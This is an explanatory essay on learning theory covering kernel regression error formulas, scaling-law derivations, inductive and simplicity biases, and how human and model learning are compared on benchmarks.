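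Simon calls this an "omniscient" solution because using the equations requires knowing the whole task, including the right answers. *More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) had already used the word for a formula that goes back to work by Peter Sollich in 2001. The formula gives the test error of kernel ridge regression, a family of methods that includes linear regression.

### Eigenmodes and learnability

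Kernel ridge regression predicts a number for a new item from the labels of the training items, and the training items most similar to the new one influence the prediction most. A function called the kernel measures how similar two items are. An optional penalty δ, the ridge, stops the learner from fitting the training labels too closely.

A kernel and a distribution of items determine a list of basic patterns, the eigenmodes. Each eigenmode assigns a number to every item. Its average square is 1, and the average product of any two different eigenmodes is 0. The target, meaning the function that gives the correct labels, is a weighted sum of eigenmodes with coefficients vᵢ. Each eigenmode also has an eigenvalue λᵢ, which measures how strongly the kernel favours it, so the eigenvalues describe the learner's inductive bias on these data. In linear regression, the eigenmodes correspond to uncorrelated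 directions in the data, and λᵢ is the variance of the data along direction i.

Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) put the formula into a simple form in *The Eigenlearning Framework*. With n examples, the first step is to find the positive number κ that satisfies

n = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ,

where the sum has one term for each eigenmode. As n grows, κ shrinks. The learnability of eigenmode i is then

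Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ).

It lies between 0 and 1, and is the fraction of vᵢ that the learner recovers on average. If the labels contain random noise with variance ε², the expected squared error on new data is

E₀ × (Σ (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + ε²), where E₀ = n/(n − Σ Lᵢ²).

The bracket adds up what the learner misses in each eigenmode, plus the noise. The factor E₀ accounts for overfitting, which happens when the learner fits noise or weak patterns as if they were strong patterns.

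The simplest case has D equal eigenvalues, no noise, no ridge and fewer than D examples. The first equation reduces to n = D × L, so every eigenmode has learnability n/D. The bracket is (1 − n/D)² times the error with no data, and E₀ is 1/(1 − n/D), so their product is 1 − n/D times the error with no data. For 25 examples in 100 dimensions, the learnability is 0.25, the bracket is 56.25 percent of the error with no data, and multiplying by E₀ = 4/3 gives 75 percent. The same result follows from geometry, because each example fixes the target along one direction, and 25 random directions in 100 dimensions contain a quarter of the target's squared length on average, which leaves 75 percent unlearned.

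Unequal eigenvalues make some targets easier to learn and others harder. Suppose 10 of the 100 directions have an eigenvalue of 28 and the other 90 have an eigenvalue of 3. The table gives the error that the equations predict, as a percentage of the error with no data.

| Examples | All eigenvalues equal | Target in the 10 strong directions | Target in the 90 weak directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 45% | 109% |
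| 25 | 75% | 14% | 97% |
| 50 | 50% | 3% | 63% |

When the target lies in the weak directions, the learner does worse with 10 examples than with none, because it fits the labels using strong directions that the target does not depend on.

With 25 examples, the 10 strong directions each have a learnability of 0.7 and the 90 weak ones each have 0.2, so the total is 10 × 0.7 + 90 × 0.2 = 25. Simon, Dickens and colleagues prove that without a ridge, the learnabilities always add up to the number of examples, n, for any kernel. Changing the kernel to make some patterns more learnable therefore makes others less learnable. They call their result a stronger version of Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem because it averages over only one complete list of basic patterns instead of every possible function.

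Their proof of this conservation law is rigorous, but their derivation of the error formula is not. The derivation assumes that replacing the eigenmodes with independent Gaussian variables of the same variances would not change the error. Real images do not satisfy this assumption exactly, so experiments have to show whether the formula works on them.

### Predicting error on real images

Wei and colleagues tested the theory on kernels they built from image-recognition networks with up to 101 layers, without training the networks further. Their kernel treats two images as similar if small changes to the network's parameters affect its outputs for both in similar ways. Regression with these kernels, the method the theory describes, was fairly accurate. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, regression with one of the kernels misclassified 19.0 percent of test images, compared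 with 15.9 percent when they fine-tuned the whole network.

They predicted the test error with generalised cross-validation, an estimator from 1978 that uses only the training data. It divides the training error by the square of the average of λ/(λ + λ̂ᵢ), where λ is the ridge in their notation and the λ̂ᵢ are eigenvalues calculated from the training data. If the average is one half, the estimated test error is four times the training error. Under an assumption about large random matrices, they prove that this estimate is close to both the omniscient formula and the true error.

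Across five image datasets, the estimator's predictions had correlations of 0.979 to 0.999 with the actual error, and over 90 percent were within 0.09 of it. On CIFAR-100, the estimator correctly predicted that the error would fall in proportion to n^(−0.124). A more traditional measure, based on the size of the fitted weights, had correlations between −0.48 and −0.79 with the actual error. It tended to rise as the error fell, so it would have led users to expect that more data would make the learner worse.

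### Whether the equations need the answer

The first objection to Simon's definition is that someone who already knows the target doesn't need a learner. Generalised cross-validation partly meets this objection, because it predicts the test error without labels for new examples. But anyone can estimate a learner's test error without a theory, by holding back some labelled examples.

The equations are more useful for questions that a single test can't answer, such as why one learner does better than another. For example, Wei and colleagues found that when networks were pretrained on other images, their eigenvalues fell more slowly, so more dimensions mattered, but the targets were better aligned with the strong dimensions. Researchers often suppose instead that pretraining helps because it reduces the data to fewer important dimensions. Wei and colleagues could see both effects only because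 the formula separates the eigenvalues from the coefficients.

In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) reduced what the user has to know. Calculating eigenmodes normally requires comparing every pair of items in a large sample. They found that for many common kernels and image datasets, the eigenmodes are close to Hermite polynomials, a standard family, applied to the main directions of variation in the data. Each polynomial's eigenvalue is a constant that depends on its degree, multiplied by the variance of each direction raised to that direction's power in the polynomial. If the first direction has ten times the variance of the second, the polynomial based on the square of the first has an eigenvalue 100 times that of the polynomial based on the square of the second.

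They used the variances and an estimate of the target's coefficients to predict how error falls with more data on CIFAR-5m, ImageNet and a set of photographed house numbers. They call the result a proof of concept for theories that predict a learner's performance from the structure of a dataset. The method avoids calculating the eigenmodes, but the user still has to estimate the coefficients from labelled examples. It works less well on simple datasets such as handwritten digits and tables of numbers, because their distributions look less Gaussian than those of complex photographs.

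The no-free-lunch theorems show that a learner's performance depends on the target, so no theory of this kind could avoid the objection entirely. Langford's mathematician could derive every equation above without leaving the room, but would need outside data to calculate a number from them.

### A perfect account of a poor learner

The second objection is that the definition does not require the learner to perform well. A learner that ignores its data and always predicts 0 is solved in Simon's sense, because its test error is exactly Σ vᵢ² + ε².

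In a less artificial example from Simon, Dickens and colleagues, the theory explains exactly why a kernel method fails but doesn't make it succeed. Each item is a string of 21 bits, all strings are equally likely, and the label is 1 or −1 depending on whether the number of ones is odd. They consider kernels that stay the same when the data are rotated, which include those of very wide, fully connected networks. The conservation law shows that with any such kernel, the error after n examples is at least (1 − n/2²⁰)² times its value with no data, so reducing it to a quarter takes at least 524,288 examples. A different learner could consider only rules that check whether the number of ones in some subset of the bits is odd. By the worst-case bound for finite classes, 1,756 examples are enough for that learner to reach an error of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence.

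Simon's definition therefore describes when theorists understand a method, not when they have solved machine learning. Understanding methods would still help people choose between them. Simon points out that nearest-neighbour prediction, kernel smoothing, spline interpolation, decision trees, clustering and support vector machines are all widely used, yet theorists understand none of them as well as linear regression. Practitioners compare them using rules of thumb, such as that nearest neighbours work best in few dimensions with little noise. If they had equations predicting each method's performance, they could compare the methods on the same task before running any of them. Simon has partly solved the nearest-neighbour rule for items that lie on a circle or a two-dimensional torus. Even with complete solutions for every method on the list, people could only pick the best of those methods,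 and there might be a better one that nobody has invented.

### From kernels to neural networks

The regression equations already apply to one kind of neural network. As a network gets wider and its initial weights shrink at the usual rate, each weight moves less during training, but the changes together still have a large effect on the output. In the limit of infinite width, training on squared error is equivalent to kernel regression. Theorists call this the lazy regime.

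Unlike lazy networks, most useful networks learn features, which means that training changes how their inner layers respond to an item. A wide network can learn features if its initial output is scaled down in proportion to its width instead of the square root of its width. Simon and colleagues, who argued in 2026 that a scientific theory of deep learning is coming, note that the kernel equations often overestimate how much data feature-learning networks need.

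Some properties of kernel learning carry over to networks that learn features. Karkada and colleagues trained small networks of this kind and measured how long each took to learn a particular polynomial. The time was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the polynomial's eigenvalue, so the networks learned the polynomials in the order that kernel theory predicts. In the earlier example, where one variance was ten times the other, a network would take about ten times longer to learn the pattern in the weaker direction.

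Theorists can also solve deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices with no nonlinear step between them. For suitable data and initial weights, equations describe the whole course of training, in which the network learns the strongest patterns first. But such a network can only represent linear functions. Simon and colleagues report that solvable models with both nonlinear functions and nonlinear training each capture one part of the behaviour of real networks, and that nobody has a unified framework for them.

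### Predicting how language models improve with data

For large language models, theorists have mostly tried to predict the rate of improvement instead of the error itself. Experiments show that a model's test loss falls as a power law in the amount of data, the size of the model and the computation used in training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent. Companies use these scaling laws to plan expensive training runs, but they find the exponents by training smaller models instead of deriving them from theory.

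*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives the exponent for data from two properties of text. The correlation between two tokens (words or parts of words) that are n positions apart falls roughly as n^(−β). In a sample of P tokens, random variation hides any correlation weaker than about 1/√P. A model can therefore use only the context within about P^(1/(2β)) tokens, the distance at which n^(−β) falls to 1/√P.

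The other property is how much a longer context helps. The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens, exceeds its eventual minimum by an amount proportional to n^(−γ). If n is the usable distance, the excess loss should therefore shrink in proportion to P^(−γ/(2β)). If β were 1 and γ were 0.325, 100 times as much data would let the model use 10 times as much context and cut the excess loss by slightly more than half.

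The formula has no adjustable parameters, and its predictions closely matched the learning curves of two types of language model trained from scratch on computer-generated children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. But a forecaster would still have to train one good model before using the formula, because there are too many possible contexts to estimate γ by counting. Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ from the losses of trained models, which gave 0.325 for the stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia. Different architectures gave consistent values for the stories, which suggests that γ is a property of the text.

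The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the context within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods. The formula applies only when data are the limiting factor, and it gives the slope of the learning curve but not its height, so it does not meet Simon's standard. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives scaling laws from word frequencies instead, and concludes that a comprehensive theory would also have to explain the numerical values of the exponents.

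### The case for a science of deep learning

Simon and colleagues predict that a theory will emerge that they call "learning mechanics", by analogy with physics. It would describe averages over many parameters and examples, much as the gas laws describe pressure without tracking each molecule.

One example is the sharpness of the loss, which measures how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction. Suppose the loss is a simple bowl with sharpness s, and gradient descent uses step size η. Each step multiplies the displacement from the bottom by 1 − ηs, so the distance grows if s is greater than 2/η. In experiments where each step used all the training data, the sharpness of real networks rose to about 2/η and then stayed there. With a step size of 0.02, it would level off near 100. Theorists have since explained that the network does not diverge at this point because the oscillations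 push it towards regions where the sharpness is lower.

Theory has also produced a method that engineers use. The best step size normally changes as a network gets wider, so finding it for a large network takes a lot of compute. An analysis of infinitely wide networks showed how to scale the initial weights and step sizes so that the best settings stay nearly constant as width grows. Engineers can then tune a small network and reuse its settings for a large one. The method helps them train the large network well but doesn't predict its error.

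Simon and colleagues respond to the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory by arguing that the most informative systems are recent, that far more researchers now work on the problem, and that experiments are inexpensive and precise. They concede that a theory of large language models will take considerable time, but argue that partial theories are useful before then. Some sceptics think that AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues expect human experts to remain involved, but this is a forecast about AI progress and does not follow from the evidence for their theory.

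*Quick paper review*, a response posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that the paper makes a case for investing in learning mechanics but not for the prediction in its title. It adds that the proposal is more a theory of important aspects of deep learning than of deep learning as a whole. The criticism is fair if "theory" means an omniscient solution for realistic networks. Simon and colleagues themselves list ten open problems, including how to predict scaling exponents, how to describe natural data and whether networks minimise some kind of complexity. They expect these problems to be solved within the next decade. Existing results make that plausible for particular quantities, but there is not yet a general formula for a network's test error, even for someone who knows the task completely.

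### Dogra's definition of a solvable problem

In *Man, Machine, and Mathematics*, Dogra (2026) proposes a broader theory and defines "solved" differently. The theory begins with a space of possible answers and a loss that measures how bad each one is. A gradient flow is an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Dogra counts a problem as solvable if some answer minimises the loss and every gradient flow that stays close enough to that answer converges to it.

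The main technical requirement is the Łojasiewicz inequality. It says that near the solution, for some constant C and some power α from ½ up to but not including 1,

(loss − minimum loss)^α ≤ C × (steepness of the loss).

The inequality means that the loss surface must not become almost flat while the loss is still well above its minimum. Three losses, each with a minimum at x = 0, show how this affects the speed of convergence. For x², the inequality holds with α = ½, and the flow takes 0.8 units of time to move from x = 0.5 to x = 0.1. For x⁴, it holds with α = ¾, and the same move takes 12 units. For e^(−1/x²), which is extremely flat near its minimum, the inequality fails for every allowed α, and the move takes about 7 × 10³⁶ units. The inequality guarantees a predictable rate of convergence as well as convergence itself.

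A computer can't search an infinite space of answers directly, so it adjusts a finite number of parameters. Dogra compares two one-parameter methods for finding a point in a square that is 200 units wide. If the parameter moves the answer along a straight line, gradient descent always finds the best point on the line, but some targets are at least 100 units from it. If the parameter moves the answer along a spiral whose turns are about 6 units apart, every target is within about 3 units of the curve, but gradient descent usually gets stuck on the wrong turn. Neural networks resemble the spiral because they can come close to far more answers than a linear method with the same number of parameters, but are harder to optimise.

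Dogra's goal is a "universal convergence theorem" that would state exactly when a method can solve a problem that is solvable in principle. The results so far are more limited. One theorem gives conditions under which the loss, as a function of the parameters, satisfies a similar inequality near a stopping point. Training then converges at a predictable rate, but not necessarily to the best answer. A second result shows how to continue from a stopping point by adding parameters that leave the current answer unchanged but allow further improvement. It assumes that training has already brought the method close to the solution. Dogra says the work focuses on teaching and conjecture and leaves proofs and numerical tests to other sources.

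The framework's largest omission is data. Dogra says that data influence the choice of loss and method, but they do not appear as a variable after that choice. The framework therefore has no variable for the number of training examples, and cannot describe how error falls as that number grows or distinguish training error from test error.

Training can converge quickly to a model that predicts poorly on new data. This can happen in linear regression with 25 noiseless examples in 100 dimensions, where the loss is the training error plus a tiny ridge penalty. The loss has a single minimum and satisfies the Łojasiewicz inequality with α = ½, so gradient flow converges to the minimum exponentially fast and the problem is solvable in Dogra's sense. But if the eigenvalues of the input covariance are all equal, the test error at that minimum is still about 75 percent of its value with no data.

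The loss could instead be the average error over every item the source might produce. Its minimum would be the right answer, but nobody could calculate the gradient without knowing the source and the correct labels. Dogra's standard loss for regression, the squared distance from the solution itself, has the same problem. A convergence theorem can show that training will reach the minimum of a loss, but a theory of learning also has to show how close a minimum calculated from limited data is to the truth.

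## Matching human learning on the problems of the real world

Langford's own test for a solution, which involves no theorem, is whether a machine learns as well as people do on the problems people actually face. Most of the labellings and sequences used in the impossibility proofs never occur in practice, so those proofs don't rule out a learner that meets this standard. But Langford's main point is that we can only tell whether a learner meets it by looking at the world.

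### Langford's argument from bias

The argument in *The Limits of Learning Theory* has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A learner must have a bias.
2. The bias must be the right one. A learner that predicts 1 when the answer is 0 has a bias, but not a helpful one.
3. The problems that occur in the real world determine which bias is right.
4. Theorems alone do not reveal what those problems are, so a mathematician who only proves theorems cannot solve machine learning.

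Few people dispute the first premise. According to *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell proved that a learner without a bias cannot do better than memorising.

The second premise needs a qualification, because a learner with the wrong bias can still succeed. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, distinguishes restriction biases, which exclude some rules, from soft biases, which only make some rules less preferred. One of his examples is fitting polynomials to data. A learner restricted to powers up to x² cannot represent a more complicated curve. Another learner allows powers up to x¹⁵ but penalises the higher ones more heavily, so it uses them only when they improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. On three problems of varying complexity, the penalised learner did at least as well at every sample size as both the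 restricted learner and an unpenalised one.

A learner with a badly chosen soft bias can therefore still succeed, but it needs more data. Solomonoff's predictor is an extreme case of soft bias, since it gives every computable source some weight. A mathematician could design a learner that eventually succeeds on a very wide range of problems, but how much data it needs would still depend on how well its bias fits the world.

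Langford supports the third premise by comparing machine learning with physics. A mathematician can work out how planets would move if gravity weakened with the square of distance, or with the cube, but only observation shows which of these describes our universe.

Langford thinks a purely empirical approach can succeed because evolution produced humans. But evolution took a very long time, so its success doesn't show that such an approach would be practical. He hoped that mathematics would make the search faster. It can provide computational shortcuts, such as the later method that lets engineers tune a small network and reuse its settings for a large one. People can also use mathematics to describe a bias that works well in one domain abstractly enough to apply it in another.

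Symmetry is a good example of such a transfer. Image-recognition networks usually work better if they treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. The same mathematics covers rotations, which matter for molecules because rotating a molecule does not change its properties. Wilson describes experiments in which a soft preference for rotational symmetry worked as well on molecules as building the symmetry in, and much better on data where the symmetry was only approximate or absent. Mathematics allowed researchers to extend the idea from images to molecules, but they needed chemistry to know that molecules have this symmetry.

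### What real problems have in common

One reader of Langford's post asked whether a single bias would work for all real learning problems or whether each kind of problem would need its own. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that a general preference for simplicity works for many of them, because real data are far simpler than random data.

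They tested this by compressing labels. Suppose 50,000 images each belong to one of ten categories. Listing the labels directly takes about 166,000 bits. A classifier that typically gives the correct label a probability of one half reduces this to one bit per image, or 50,000 bits. Someone who has the images, those bits and a description of the classifier can recover every label. If the description takes fewer than 116,000 bits, the classifier has compressed the labels.

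The probability of compressing random labels by even 100 bits is less than 1 in 10²⁹. Goldblum and colleagues used networks to greatly compress the labels of two standard image datasets and of most of the tabular datasets they tried. This is overwhelming evidence that such labels do not come from the uniform distribution in Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem.

They then trained convolutional networks, which are designed for images, on tables of data on topics such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements. They turned each row into a picture in which each pixel held the value of one column. Neighbouring pixels had no special relationship, so the assumptions that suit these networks to photographs did not help, but the networks still predicted well.

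Goldblum and colleagues explain this with a bound that extends the finite-class formula to an unlimited list of rules. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)),

where n is the number of independent examples and K is the length in bits of the trained network's compressed description, using a suitable code fixed in advance. With 50,000 examples, no training errors and 95 percent confidence, a 2,000-bit description guarantees a test error of at most about 12 percent, and a 20,000-bit description guarantees 37 percent. On the tables, the bounds nearly matched the actual test error. Wilson cites a related bound of 16.6 percent for a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, where guessing would be wrong 90 percent of the time.

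The theorem shows that if a rule with a short description fits enough data, it will also work on new data from the same source. This does not require the world to be simple, but the theorem cannot guarantee that such a rule exists. People have found such rules for photographs and airline delays, so the bound supports Langford's third premise.

Goldblum and colleagues also looked for this preference for simplicity in language models. They generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15, and measured each sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose. Larger versions of GPT-3 gave simple sequences higher probability than smaller versions did.

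GPT-3 might have learned this preference from its training text, so the researchers repeated the test on untrained versions of an older model, GPT-2, with random parameters. Sequences of ten symbols that repeated a short block were exponentially more likely than sequences with no repetition. Training made the preference stronger. Repetition is a narrow kind of simplicity, but the result shows that some of the bias is present before training.

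### Varying the strength of the bias

This evidence leaves open whether a preference for simplicity is what makes neural networks work, because they differ from other learners in many other ways. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by changing the strength of the preference while keeping the architecture the same.

Their items were strings of seven bits. There are 128 of these, and 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, ways to label them with 0 or 1. They set the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times, recorded the labelling it produced each time, and measured the labelling's complexity with a standard compression method. For the type of network they used, drawing the parameters from a wider distribution weakens the preference for simple labellings. They compared a narrow distribution (standard deviation 1) with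 a wide one (standard deviation 8).

They then trained both versions on 64 of the strings until every label was correct, tested them on the other 64, and repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. About 2 × 10¹⁹ labellings fit the training data perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random is wrong on half the test strings on average. When the true labelling was simple, the network with the stronger bias made far fewer errors than the other. Its advantage shrank as the true labelling became more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex ones.

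The exact strength of the bias matters so much because the number of labellings with complexity K grows roughly like 2ᴷ. The strongly biased network gives each of them a probability of roughly 2⁻ᴷ, so all levels of complexity are about equally likely. If the probability fell only like 2^(−0.8K), a random network would be 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, times more likely to produce a labelling of complexity 100 than one of complexity 20. Mingard and colleagues estimate that even their weakly biased network made the simplest labellings about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average one. It still mostly produced complex labellings, because there are so many more of them.

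They found the same pattern on real images. On 1,000 handwritten digits and 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, widening the distribution of the initial parameters raised the test error. For the digits, they also confirmed that the wider distribution made complex functions more likely. These systems were too large for the full calculation they had done on the seven-bit strings, so the explanation here relies on the results being similar to those for the strings.

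Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why large networks generalise at all. They treat why some networks generalise better than others as a separate question, and think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases that arise during training.

### Where a preference for simplicity does worse

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, found real tasks on which a different bias works better than simplicity. Their result weakens the hope that a mathematician could justify simplicity for every real problem. They changed the activation function, the curve that each unit of a network applies to its input, because earlier work had traced much of the simplicity bias to the usual curves. After describing the curve by about 50 adjustable points, they trained a network with the curve fixed, then adjusted the curve to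 reduce the network's error on held-out data. They repeated both steps with new initial weights each time, so that the curve would work for later networks too.

For classifying images, the best curves looked much like the ones engineers already use and barely improved accuracy. The learned curves made a clear difference on other tasks. Standard networks generally did worse than decision trees on 16 tables of real data, and the learned curves closed the gap by letting the networks represent more complex functions. Teney and colleagues suggest that a small change to an entry in a table, such as from one day of the week to the next, can change the answer abruptly, whereas similar images usually have the same label.

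The learned curves helped considerably when the network had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten categories. A learning problem includes its loss, so changing the form of the output and how it is scored can change which bias is right, even for the same images.

These results are compatible with those of Goldblum and colleagues, who also used tables. A preference for simplicity does much better than chance on tables, and a more suitable bias does even better.

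Sterkenburg raises the more basic difficulty that every predictor prefers sequences with short descriptions in some code, so saying that a learner prefers simplicity means nothing until someone specifies the code. The networks' preferences resemble those of a particular compression method, and researchers still have to explain why that method suits real data.

If that is right, the match between networks and data is a further fact about the world, and Langford's third premise stands. The evidence does count against the more pessimistic view that every new problem needs its own specially designed learner. Mingard and colleagues suggest using the success of neural networks across the sciences to learn about the structure of nature.

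### Whether finding the bias is the same as solving the problem

Replying to the reader's question about a single bias under *The Limits of Learning Theory*, a commenter, probably Langford, writes that some biases can solve a diverse range of problems and that people seem to have them built in. But he adds that the best bias for any one problem is the solution to that problem, so looking for a good bias may only be another way of looking for a good predictor.

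This is true of a single problem, since a learner that already prefers the correct rule needs no data. With many problems, the two searches are distinct. Goldblum and colleagues mention a nearly state-of-the-art image-recognition model whose code fits in 280 characters. The code specifies much of the bias, while the millions of numbers in a trained network of this sort come from the data. The same code can be reused on a different set of images.

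Choosing between biases can also take little data. Goldblum and colleagues imagine someone who tries 100 million models and keeps the one that does best on 20,000 held-out examples. With 99 percent confidence, that model's true error is less than 3.4 percentage points above its measured error. They add that tens of thousands of examples would be enough to choose among all the models that fit in 280 characters, though nobody could train that many. That number of examples seems optimistic, because at eight bits per character, their formula still allows a gap of about 12 percentage points between true and measured error with 50,000 examples.

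A learner can also acquire a bias from earlier problems. Feinman (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, notes that a child can learn the word "fork" from one or a few forks. One reason is the shape bias, a tendency to assume that objects with the same name have the same shape. Neural networks trained to recognise objects also develop this bias, although nobody programs it in. The learner picks up the bias from its first few hundred words and then uses it to learn the next one.

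This is consistent with Langford's argument, because the bias still comes from contact with the world. But the theorist might then only have to design a learner that can find good biases, provided that its initial bias is good enough to get started.

### Which human abilities count

Human learning is not ideal, and a machine that learned exactly as people do would share its faults. *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* (Piasini, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people tended to choose the simpler of two explanations for uncertain data, in ways that matched formal theories that penalise flexible explanations. People kept doing this even when it made their answers worse, while certain neural networks did not.

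On many tasks, machines already do better than people. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial reasoning by asking about the positions of objects, including how the answers change when something moves. On questions such as which objects are closest, people were right 87.2 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 94.2 percent. When the questions depended on a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near another, the figures were 71.3 and 85.6 percent. People often answered as if nothing had moved. The comparison is approximate because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions.

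Such scores measure performance after training, not how much experience a learner needed to reach it. One learner may need ten examples and another ten million to reach the same score. The AI researcher François Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account how much it already knew, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from earlier ones.

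ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games from the foundation Chollet co-founded, is meant to measure this kind of learning. Players get no instructions for the task and have to figure out how each game works. *VISTA* (2026) describes how researchers set the human standard for this and two other collections of games.

| Games | People tested | Conditions | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 486 members of the public, ten per game | First attempt, no instructions, at most 30 minutes per game | Number of actions taken by a typical player who completed the level |
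| GameWorld | Two computer science graduate students | 170 tasks, 100 actions per task | Results of the student who had not seen the games before |
| AI GameStore | 106 people recruited online | Ten random games each, two minutes per game | Accuracy, such as 95.0 percent on mazes |

A machine could reach human level by one of these standards and miss it by another. The ARC-AGI-3 reference leaves out everyone who did not complete the level, and the designers kept a game even if only two of its ten players finished it. If two people complete a level in 40 and 60 actions and the other eight fail, the standard is 60 actions. A machine that needs 70 actions misses that standard, even though it did better than most of the people who tried.

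Current AI systems can learn some new tasks from little data, as Singhal and colleagues' language model did with 200 labelled examples. Wilson gives the example of language models trained only to complete text. Without any change to their parameters, they predicted the next values in a series of measurements about as well as models built for that purpose.

Whether this counts as learning efficiently depends on how one treats the earlier training. A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 3.5 billion words in 80 years, while large language models train on trillions. If all of that training counts as experience, the models need far more experience than people do. But a newborn child also benefits from the results of evolution, which Langford counts as an empirical approach to machine learning. If a model's general training is treated as the equivalent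 of evolution, the fair comparison is between its 200 examples and the few forks the child sees. Neither way of counting is clearly right, since general training also supplies facts that people have to learn during their lives.

### One correct answer or many in a row

The criterion matters even for very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably the best language models solve elementary problems, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. It tests 18 models on 544 questions, written in groups of four close variants.

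The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the models' average fell to 85.8 percent, which means they failed about one group in seven. The best model reached 92.4 percent. When the models could make several attempts and needed only one success, all five scored 100 percent, so by that measure they have solved the exam.

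Part of the drop follows from arithmetic, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on questions about text and symbols.

The results do not show how often these models fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues started each group of variants from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. They also chose only questions where a failure would look absurd to a person. People make careless mistakes too, so to show that the models are less reliable than people, we would need people to answer the same variants repeatedly.

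The consistency a solution needs depends on its use. At 97 percent accuracy, a model makes about 30 mistakes in 1,000 answers. Someone who checks every answer may find that acceptable, but a system that acts on unchecked answers may be unsafe.
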